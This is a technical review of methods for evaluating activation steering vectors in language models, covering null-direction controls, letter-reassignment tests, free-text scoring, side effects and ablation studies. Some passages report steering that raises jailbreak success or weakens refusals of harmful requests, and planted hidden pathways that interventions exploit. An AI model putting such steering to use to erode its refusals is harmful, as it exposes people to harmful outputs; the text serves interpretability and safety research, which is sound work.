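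Isotropic vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect of 4.23. If effects were linear, this average would be zero, because v and −v are equally likely draws. Some of the apparent reduction in sycophancy must therefore come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. But the effects of adding and subtracting the steering vector average only 0.17, so nearly all of its effect depends on the sign. Subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 therefore doesn't give the part of the effect that is specific to its direction.

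Luo and colleagues then grouped all 960 null directions by their cosine with the steering vector.

| Average cosine | Number of vectors | Mean effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
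| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

The effect depends on direction, but it levels off early as the cosine rises. Vectors with a cosine of only 0.30 produced nearly three quarters of the full effect. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from a generic disturbance alone, but weak evidence that the model has one special direction for sycophancy. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and the three families differ in more than their cosines, so the table can't show that the cosine itself causes the effect.

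A separate experiment on the same model avoids part of this problem. The researchers built vectors with a chosen cosine to the gradient ∇s and matched their KL as before. A cosine of 0.02 gave an effect of 1.70, 0.05 gave 2.50, 0.10 gave 3.42 and 0.20 gave 4.27. The largest effect among the 320 isotropic vectors was 2.78, so a slight alignment with the gradient, with a cosine somewhere between 0.05 and 0.07, is enough to beat all of them. The steering vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.15.

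### Why shuffled vectors stay close to the original

The four sign-randomised vectors that matched or beat the steering vector had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Because they pointed in similar directions to the steering vector, their success is little evidence that unrelated directions work equally well.

Luo and colleagues derive a number, A, that predicts how strongly shuffled vectors will resemble the original. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let aᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of each pair's difference that lies along it. The shuffled vector w = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ has a component along u of (1/n) Σ εᵢaᵢ. Because the signs are independent, the product of two different signs averages to zero, and only the squared terms remain:

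average squared component along u = (1/n²) Σ aᵢ²

average squared length of w = (1/n²) Σ |dᵢ|²

The cosine is the component divided by the length, so its typical size is about

A = √(Σ aᵢ² / Σ |dᵢ|²)

The factor 1/n² has cancelled, so collecting more pairs does not by itself make the shuffled vectors less like the original.

For the three differences used earlier, (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 3), the mean is (2, 1) and u = (2, 1)/√5. The values of aᵢ are 5/√5, 3/√5 and 7/√5, and their squares add up to 16.6. The squared lengths of the differences are 5, 5 and 13, which add up to 23. A is therefore √(16.6/23), or about 0.85.

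We can check this by listing every shuffle. Flipping only the first pair gives (−2, −1) + (2, −1) + (2, 3) = (2, 1), which points in exactly the original direction. Flipping only the second gives (2, 5), which has a cosine of 0.75 with the original, and flipping only the third gives (2, −3), which has a cosine of 0.12. The other four shuffles are the negatives of these three and of the original. The root mean square of all eight cosines is 0.80, close to A.

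Dividing by three gives (0.67, 0.33) for the first flip, a vector only a third as long as the original. An ordinary sign-flip test would use this difference in length, because the activation differences add up under the real labels and cancel under wrong ones. Rescaling every vector to the same length or the same KL removes that information.

If all pairs have the same difference, A is 1, and every shuffled vector points along the original or directly against it, unless the signs cancel completely. About half of the null directions would then match the steering vector after rescaling, so the steering vector could never pass the test. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering works better when the pairs' differences point in similar directions, so shuffled controls tend to be least informative for the data that produce the best steering vectors.

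For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the cosine was 0.58. Luo and colleagues also calculated both numbers for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, using two related Qwen models. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and its correlation with A was 0.98. They recommend reporting A and the cosines alongside any shuffled control. Doing so requires no further model runs. When A is high, failing the test provides little evidence about unrelated directions, although the p-value is still correct if exchangeability holds.

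One way to reduce the resemblance is to flip the signs of exactly half of the pairs, so that whatever all the differences share cancels. Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment, with eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. They wanted to find out whether any vector could pass the whole test, including the requirement about the worst-affected items. They tried vectors that make the model continue English text in French and vectors that make its text less toxic, in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 999 null directions per family. The French vectors passed in both models, but the vector against toxicity passed only in DeepSeek.

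Vectors for very obvious changes, such as switching language, can therefore pass the test. But these vectors were tested against the balanced version of the shuffled control, and the sycophancy vector against the original version, so the results aren't directly comparable. None of the vectors still passed when the analysis allowed for a slight violation of exchangeability, with a sensitivity parameter of 1.10. By convention, this value means that the odds of a given text in a pair being the positive one can be as high as 1.1 to 1, instead of even.

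The results for truthfulness were weaker on new data. Luo and colleagues used a set of factual claims to build new vectors in three models, then tested them on 1,024 further claims. None of the vectors passed the full test. In Qwen3-14B, the vector moved the score in the intended direction on average, but the uncorrected p-value against sign-randomised vectors was 0.18.

### How many null directions a claim needs

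If k of B null directions do at least as well as the steering vector, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the steering vector as one of the draws, so p can't fall below 1/(B + 1), even if no null direction matches the steering vector's effect.

Comparing a vector with several families makes a false positive more likely, and the Holm correction adjusts for this. With three families, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any corrected value that is smaller than the one before it to match. With 100 draws per family, a vector that outperforms every draw has a smallest corrected value of 3/101, or 0.0297. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws and realised that no vector, however specific, could reach their threshold of 0.01. With 320 draws, the minimum is 3/321, or 0.00935.

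The sycophancy vector came close to passing. Four of the sign-randomised vectors matched or beat it, so p was 5/321, or 0.01558. If only two had, p would have been 3/321, and its mean effect would have passed against all three families.

### Controls across 109 interventions

After fixing every layer and strength, Raj tested the 109 distinct interventions from the behaviour-capability protocol. Raj compared each one with three controls: 20 isotropic vectors of equal length, 20 label-shuffled vectors of equal length, and isotropic vectors matched on off-target KL. To match KL, Raj used 48 prompts from the other six behaviours and accepted a strength if its KL was within 10% of the steering vector's. Matching succeeded in 94.7% of attempts overall but only 82% in Mistral.

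Each kind of null direction had an average gain of between 0.001 and 0.003, compared with 0.124 for the steering vectors.

These averages make the controls look easier to beat than they were. A random or shuffled vector is as likely as its opposite, so the effects of these vectors can be large and still average out to almost nothing. The table gives a more informative comparison: how often the steering vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the gains from its null directions.

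| Model | Interventions | Equal length | Label-shuffled | KL-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 90.6% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 30 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 24 | 100% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| All | 109 | 96.3% | 72.5% | 84.4% |

Matching KL instead of length lowered the overall figure from 96.3% to 84.4%. So in some cases the steering vector probably beat random vectors of equal length only because it disturbed the model more. The shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat, especially in Llama 3.1. They may have stayed close to the originals there, as they did in *SteerCheck*, but Raj doesn't report the cosine similarities.

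With only 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest values. A vector no different from its null directions would exceed it by chance 5% to 10% of the time, or in 5 to 10 of the 109 interventions. The actual numbers were 105, 79 and 92. The 109 interventions aren't independent tests, because many use the same vector at different strengths, but chance is still very unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

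The evidence for any single intervention is much weaker, and Raj presents these percentages as descriptive. With 20 null directions per family, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and correcting for three families raises it to 0.14. A researcher would need at least 59 null directions per family to reach 0.05 for one vector against all three.

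## Testing which behaviour changed and what else changed with it

Even when a steering vector has a larger effect than every null direction, researchers may have mislabelled the behaviour it changes. To find out which behaviour changed, they keep the vector fixed and change the test so that each explanation implies a different result.

### Reassigning the answer letters

Gao and colleagues call their version of this test cross-encoding evaluation. They used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. The test has five steps:

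1. Ask the model to classify each behaviour, with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected.
2. Record the activation at the last token before the answer. Subtract the activation for the taboo context from the one for the expected context, and average over up to 2,048 pairs.
3. Freeze the vector, the layer and the strength.
4. Reassign the letters, for example so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal.
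5. Score the same held-out questions in two ways. The meaning effect is how far steering raises the log-probability of A, which now means expected, relative to B, which now means taboo. The old-letter effect makes the same comparison between C and A, which had those meanings in step 1.

The researchers also built vectors from taboo to normal and from normal to expected. The table averages the effects of all three vectors over four models, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of equal length.

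| Meanings of A, B and C | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The old-letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under every reassignment. The vectors probably contain some meaning as well, even though the meaning effect was −0.33. The two scores share a letter, so a vector that only raised C by 1.5 and lowered A by 1.5 would have an old-letter effect of 3.00 and a meaning effect, A minus B, of −1.5. The actual meaning effect is higher than that.

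The researchers also tested whether the effect depended on the letters or on their positions in the list. They shuffled the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect depended more on the identifier than on its position, though it was weaker with the new identifiers. Qwen was the only model in which the meaning effect (2.20) was larger than the old-letter effect (1.55).

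The letter effect seems to come from the model preparing its answer. When the researchers read the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the old-letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 in probability. The meaning effect was also close to zero, so reading the activations earlier didn't fix the vector.

They then looked for the part of the vector that produces the effect. For many prompts, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits with respect to the activation, and kept the 4 to 16 main directions of these gradients. The part of the vector within those directions had 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the old-letter effect, while the rest produced 1.0%. The evidence that the vector follows letters comes from the reassignments. This concentration alone would not show it, since any change in a multiple-choice answer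 has to alter the letters' logits.

On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that the model labels bad, ok or good, the meaning effect averaged over the four models was positive and larger than the old-letter effect under all five reassignments. The layer may explain part of the difference between this result and the main NormBank result. Most of the Social Chemistry vectors acted near the middle of the network, whereas the main NormBank vectors acted about three quarters of the way through. At the halfway point, the meaning effect was also larger than the old-letter effect on NormBank.

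Averaging the vectors built under all six assignments of letters to answers cancels the letters' contribution. On NormBank, this lowered the gain under the original lettering from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to answer in words. After averaging, the answers' meaning had a larger effect than their original letters in every model except Mistral.

Even a vector that follows meaning may not improve the model's judgment, because it pushes both the engineer's case and the chef's towards "expected". Gao and colleagues measured the share of pairs in which the model ranked the two contexts correctly. Compared with random vectors, both the original and the balanced vectors lowered this share by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the answer format.

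### Comparing the target with its neighbours

A vector labelled "Kantian" might make the model apply ethical theories in general. Reassigning letters can't reveal this, so the researcher needs to score a competing behaviour in the same answers. Xu and Sun did this for their Kantian and utilitarian vectors, scoring each behaviour from 0 to 1.

Prompting for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, moving the two apart by 0.75 to 1 point. In the main experiment, the vectors for the two frameworks differed in their effect on a given score by less than 0.06 on average. Comparing the text of the answers, which doesn't require a judge, showed that the two frameworks' vectors sometimes produced the same answer word for word in Llama and OLMo, and that nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered one.

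This happened because the two vectors were mostly the same. They can be written as s + d and s − d, where s is what they share and d is what distinguishes them. If they have equal length and cosine c, then d accounts for a fraction (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. Here that fraction was only 5% to 8%, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared less, and each moved answers towards its own tone. At twice their natural length, they produced 25% to 40% of the separation that prompting did. The same method can therefore produce vectors that separate two targets if the prompts differ mainly in what distinguishes those targets.

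A vector meant to reduce sycophancy may also make the model contradict users who are right. To test for this, Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A vector that makes the model more truthful should help in the first case without doing harm in the second. They tested two models and scored fixed answers in two ways. Steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed.

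### Choosing a measure of behaviour

The measure that takes the least compute is the change in the log-odds of one answer over another. It can detect small effects, but even a large change may not change which answer the model gives. An increase of 3.3 multiplies the odds by about 27, but if the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the answer's probability is still only 2.6%. On the 1,024 factual claims mentioned earlier, Luo and colleagues' vector raised the log-odds of the correct answer in Qwen3-14B by 0.37 on average, without a clear gain in accuracy.

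Reading one generated answer can have the opposite problem and miss a real effect of steering. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. The prompt offered a car now or a better one in a year, and ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter option", so steering appeared to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could easily have given the myopic answer. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens.

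The answer format matters too, because steering that succeeds on a multiple-choice question can fail in free text. In a single example, Pres and colleagues instructed the model never to let users change it, then added a corrigibility vector and asked permission to make its tone more formal. The model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when given two options, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

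They therefore propose four requirements for a measure: it should resemble the intended use, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparisons between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline. Their measure uses 50 open-ended questions per behaviour, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that opposes it. It reports the change in log-likelihood separately for each group of continuations, after rescaling. On the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, the myopia vector lowered the rescaled log-likelihood by 0.02 for the myopic texts and by 0.05 for the opposing texts. The difference alone would suggest a gain of 0.03 for myopia, although both groups had become less likely. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the measure doesn't show what Llama would write.

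Gao and colleagues compared letter scores with free text. They applied three of Panickssery and colleagues' vectors to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 918 answers to open-ended questions. Three language models rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and the researchers took the median. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Vector | Model | Change in log-odds, answer letters | Change in free-text rating |
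|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 [2.26, 3.38] | 0.29 [−0.65, 1.24] |
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 [2.86, 4.84] | 2.72 [1.66, 3.82] |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 [2.03, 3.56] | −0.36 [−0.96, 0.04] |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 [2.90, 4.70] | 0.10 [−0.16, 0.44] |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 [−1.17, 0.58] | 1.74 [1.00, 2.55] |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 [−1.25, −0.08] | 0.49 [−0.04, 1.13] |

The refusal vectors worked only in the letter tests, and the 7B sycophancy vector worked only in the free-text tests. The letter tests used strength 1 and the free-text tests used strength 2, so the effect sizes in the two columns aren't comparable. But strength alone is unlikely to explain such different patterns.

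Poor judging is also an unlikely explanation. Two people rated 180 of the answers without knowing which model or steering strength had produced them, and a third person settled the larger disagreements. The language models' ratings correlated at 0.93 with the final human ratings, about the same as the correlation between the first two people's ratings. Automatic judges may agree less well with people on other tasks, and Luo and colleagues' automatic judge failed its check against human raters.

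In the contrariness test, human ratings of free text changed the conclusion for both models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had looked contrary on the fixed answers, but in its free text, steering raised the share of answers that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not lower it when the user was right. Qwen3-14B had passed one of the fixed-answer tests, but steering hardly changed its free text.

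Raj also tested free-text answers in four models, using 24 prompts per behaviour and a language-model judge that scored answers from 0 to 4. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

In free text, adding the vector again increased sycophancy but not refusal. Hallucination increased whether the vector was added or subtracted, which suggests that the vector disturbed the model's output generally more than it controlled hallucination.

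*How Controllable Are Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) specified behaviours at three levels of detail, from what to express to how to put it into concrete text, and found that control often weakened at the finer levels.

### Side effects

A vector can produce the intended behaviour and still make the model worse at other things, such as writing fluently. Raj removed 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, with the refusal vector subtracted or the hallucination vector added. Excluding these sets makes scoring possible but leaves some of the worst failures out of the average ratings, so a report should count these failures separately.

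How much accuracy a model loses under steering depends on the method. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, fixed one steering strength for each method and measured accuracy on four sets of reading, knowledge and language tasks. In Llama models, mean-difference vectors often had little effect on accuracy, while vectors from principal components caused larger and more consistent losses. An average over a few benchmarks can still miss losses on other tasks, as with the arithmetic losses under Raj's capability budgets.

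Comparing methods at a single strength can also mislead, because a weak intervention usually does less damage. *SteerScope*, the test suite introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model* (2026), instead measures how side effects grow with the intended effect. In the two models it covers, any activation-steering method that had a larger intended effect than prompting also had larger side effects overall. Methods with learned interventions tended to offer a better trade-off than those without optimisation.

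Some side effects of steering appear only when the inputs change. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests and make fewer claims unsupported by their source text. Steering mostly preserved fluency, general abilities and closely related behaviours on ordinary inputs, but it consistently failed to preserve the related behaviours when the inputs shifted. A model that still refuses plainly harmful requests after steering may therefore comply when a user disguises them.

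Vectors built for other purposes can also affect safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering could raise the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour being steered.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment*, report that much of this side effect can be separated from the intended effect. They ablate a direction from the steering vector, not from the activations, and optimise that direction to restore refusals of harmful requests. One constraint keeps the output close to that of the original vector on prompts about the target behaviour, and another limits refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three behaviours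 and seven test conditions. The last column compares the new vector's effect on the target behaviour with the original's.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Optimised direction removed | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 105% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 | 113% |

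False refusals were at most about 4 percentage points higher than with the original vector, even on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The improvement also extended to three kinds of jailbreak not used in the optimisation.

This is good evidence that the intended effect doesn't require the loss of safety. It is weaker evidence that the original vector contained one harmful part that the method deleted, because both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering. Removing a direction can make the vector strengthen refusal. Suppose v = (2, 1), where the first coordinate produces the intended effect and the second weakens refusal. Deleting the second coordinate gives (2, 0), which has no effect on refusal. Removing the direction (1, 2)/√5 instead gives (1.2, −0.6), which strengthens refusal.

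### A report for one vector

The table below lists the results of these checks for the refusal vector in Llama 2 13B Chat. The first three are from Gao and colleagues.

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect | Log-odds of the refusing answer rise by 3.76 [2.90, 4.70] | The vector moves the score it was built to move |
| Re-encoded effect | With A and B swapped, the effect is 0.94 to 1.10 times the original (range for the refusal and hallucination vectors) | The effect follows the answer's meaning, not its letter |
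| Open-ended effect | Refusal rating changes by 0.10 out of 10 [−0.16, 0.44] | No clear increase in refusal in free text |
| Fluency | Not measured | Count repetitive and unfinished answers |
| Accuracy | Not measured for this vector; Ding and colleagues often found little change with mean differences in Llama models | Test this vector at the strength intended for use |
| Safety behaviour | Not measured | Test harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests |

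On this evidence, "makes the model favour refusal answers in multiple-choice questions" is a more accurate label for the vector than "refusal vector", which would be misleading.

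## Testing whether the model itself uses the direction

A vector can have a specific, correctly labelled effect and still work by a route that the model never takes on its own. Finding out means separating three claims:

- Sufficiency: adding the vector produces the behaviour.
- Necessity: removing the direction from the activations stops the behaviour.
- Natural use: later layers compute with the edited value as they would with one that the model had produced itself.

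Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. Suppose a model answers in Chinese if either of two directions indicates Chinese. Setting one direction is then enough to make it answer in Chinese, but ablating one changes nothing, because the other remains. If the model instead needs both, ablating either one stops it from answering in Chinese, but setting only one isn't enough.

Both claims also hold only under the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that another feature might compensate on other inputs, and that steering may bypass the earlier computation that normally creates the feature. The best-known evidence of necessity is the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction.

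### What to put in place of the removed component

If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the simplest ablation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

This sets the component along u to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if u = (1, 0), it turns (5, 2) into (0, 2).

Setting the component along u to zero often gives it an abnormal value. Suppose it lies between 17 and 23 on ordinary text. Setting it to zero then moves it much further than any natural change of input would, and the behaviour may stop just because the model is badly disturbed. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that activations are typically far from zero, and that most behaviours in a network are normally present to some degree.

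The alternative, introduced earlier, is to reset the component to its average:

h′ = h − (h·u)u + (μ·u)u

In the example, this sets the component to about 20. The value now depends on which examples are averaged to get μ. Ablation moves the component to a midpoint if half of the examples show the behaviour, and to a value typical when the behaviour is absent if none of them do.

Ablation needs a control too. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated a direction associated with answers that derail, in two runs on separate halves of the data. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed answers, although it changed the wording of most answers. This is good evidence, but an activation usually has only a tiny component along a random direction, so ablating that direction may remove much less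 than ablating the fitted one. A stricter control would remove an equally large component.

### The language direction

Srivastav tested whether the language direction in Qwen 3.5-2B is sufficient and whether it is necessary. At each layer, the direction is the one among the first 150 principal components along which English and Chinese activations differ most relative to their spread.

Adding the direction at layer 18 produced 99.4% Chinese characters, against 2.7% with random vectors, which shows that adding it is sufficient to switch the language. The evidence that the direction is necessary is weaker and comes only from the last layer, where ablating it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. That layer is also the most fragile, and Srivastav used random directions as a control only for steering, not for ablation. A similar ablation in Llama 3.2 1B lowered the share from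 93% to 26%, but random vectors also caused some drift between languages in that model's late layers.

The ablation sets the component to its average over English and Chinese sentences, which moves a typical Chinese activation about halfway towards English. Srivastav concludes from the drop that the model defaults to English when the language signal is missing. But adding half the average gap to English activations at the same layer, which should bring them to about the same midpoint, produced 98% Chinese characters. Either the activations during generation lie elsewhere along the direction than those of the calibration sentences, or the output depends on more than this component. In both cases, the midpoint isn't a neutral value at which the model simply defaults to English.

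### Installing and removing natural values

Ablation and large steering vectors can both create values that the model never produces. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, avoid this by copying values between natural inputs. They studied when a model declines to answer a question because it doesn't know the person, film, song or city in question. For each model, they computed a mean-difference direction between known and unknown names and measured three things:

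- Installation copies the component from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one. The score is the fraction of the natural difference in declining that this reproduces.
- Removal copies the component the other way. The score is the fraction of the difference that this eliminates.
- Rescue first makes an unknown name look known at an earlier layer, then restores the original component at the later layer. The score is the fraction of the earlier edit's effect that this reverses.

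For comparison, they ran the same tests on 147 sparse-autoencoder features that together represent whether a subject is singular or plural.

| Representation | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Singular–plural features | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

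In Llama, setting the direction to a natural value is almost enough to make the model decline, but removing the direction has little effect. This looks like the case where either of two directions is enough. That explanation is incomplete, because restoring one of the two should then reverse most of the earlier edit's effect, and it reversed only about a quarter. In Gemma, removing the direction has a larger effect than setting it to a natural value, as it would if the model needed several directions at once.

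Che and Li point out that later components can also compensate for an edit, in which case the low scores understate the direction's role. They edited only one token at one layer, and the model may store the same information at other tokens or layers.

Their results also show how steering can exaggerate a feature's importance. Earlier researchers had found a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to unknown names, and strengthening it by the published method raised the rate of declining from 33% to 79%. When Che and Li set the feature to a high but natural value at the name's last token only, the rate rose by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches, which was higher than any natural value they observed, raised the rate by 12 points.

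### Edits that work through a dormant path

Swapping in a natural value can also mislead, because the swap can have the expected effect through a path that is normally inactive, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and adds twice the second value to the third, so the output is x. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third transmits the input.

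Now we run the network on 1, but replace the component of its hidden values along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from a run on 5. The hidden values in the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the swap had changed the third value to 5, but that value is still 1. The swap changed the output by using the difference in the first value to change the second, which is normally dormant.

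Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2 model. The prompt mentions Mary and John, then breaks off just before naming the person to whom John gave some milk, and the model should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the two names in the hidden units of an MLP and another in the residual stream. The scores below give the average reduction in the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A score above 100% means that the log-odds favour the wrong name on average.

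| What the swap replaces | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Component along the part of it that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the next step is the layer's output weights, which discard at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations. Removing the discarded part of the direction eliminated most of its effect, and replacing the whole activation had no such effect. So the swap probably created a signal that this MLP doesn't normally send. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. For that direction, the next step was taken to be the three attention heads mainly responsible for copying the name.

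Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, so no signal can bypass the edit. Most steering vectors act on the residual stream, so they are less likely to fail in this way.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly along directions that don't affect the next step, so a faithful direction can include such a part too. They applied the test to the third hidden value in the toy network, which clearly passes on the input. Keeping only the part of this direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), cut the swap's effect to 20%.

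That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the swap regains its full effect. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, and without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction does. So the objection holds for the toy network, where neither version of the test identifies the right direction. In GPT-2, however, the test does distinguish the faithful direction from the misleading one.

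The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. The MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so one that consistently removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. But the groups agree about the location. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps changed the answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

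To study how often interventions succeed through the wrong path, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and disabling them showed which successful edits had relied on them. When they trained DAS with the easier-to-detect kinds of pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes on a pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. This shows that optimisation can readily find such pathways where they exist.

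Checking that the edited activation looks natural doesn't solve the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that edits often produce unnatural activations, but that these can be harmless. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that edits that succeeded through planted pathways produced, if anything, more natural activations than the other successful edits.

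This makes the small size of an edit less reassuring. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steered activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and nearly the same length, but this doesn't show that the edits worked through the model's usual mechanism. The study's comparison between tokens is more informative, because equally large disturbances at the next token had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence.

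In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on later neurons leaving their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for verb agreement when the researchers prevented DAS from using the main directions of variation. The check can't reliably detect a path in which every neuron stays within its usual range, so the true rates could be higher.

### A register that the model computes from

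Shih and colleagues built a task to test natural use by their stricter standard, which requires an edit's effect to change predictably when the next step changes. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part, which doesn't depend on the order of the moves, and a hidden bit, which does. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, with different rules for updating the bit.

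To make the edit, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between the two values of the hidden bit for each visible part, and used these differences to define a 16-dimensional subspace at layer 12. They then added the difference within this subspace at the token where the model had just written the bit. This changed the model's internal representation of the bit but left the written text the same.

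After edits within the chosen subspace, the model's next hidden bit matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. The match rate was about 2% for edits in random subspaces of the same dimension or outside the chosen subspace.

These figures alone could mean that the edit pushes the model towards a particular answer. The move-swap control tests this by keeping the edited state and changing the next move. Suppose the edit changes the bit from 0 to 1, and one move keeps the bit while another flips it. A model that computes from the edited bit should predict 1 after the first move and 0 after the second, whereas a model pushed towards "1" would predict 1 both times. The predictions matched the result of the actual move more often than the result of the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

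In another control, the researchers inserted an activation from a sequence whose next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and in the rest it gave the other sequence's next bit. So the edit supplies a state to which the model applies the current move, rather than a ready-made answer.

They also tested which attention connections carry the edit's effect. In Q8, blocking one connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the point where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. In D8, blocking any single connection removed at most 24%, and blocking four removed 69%.

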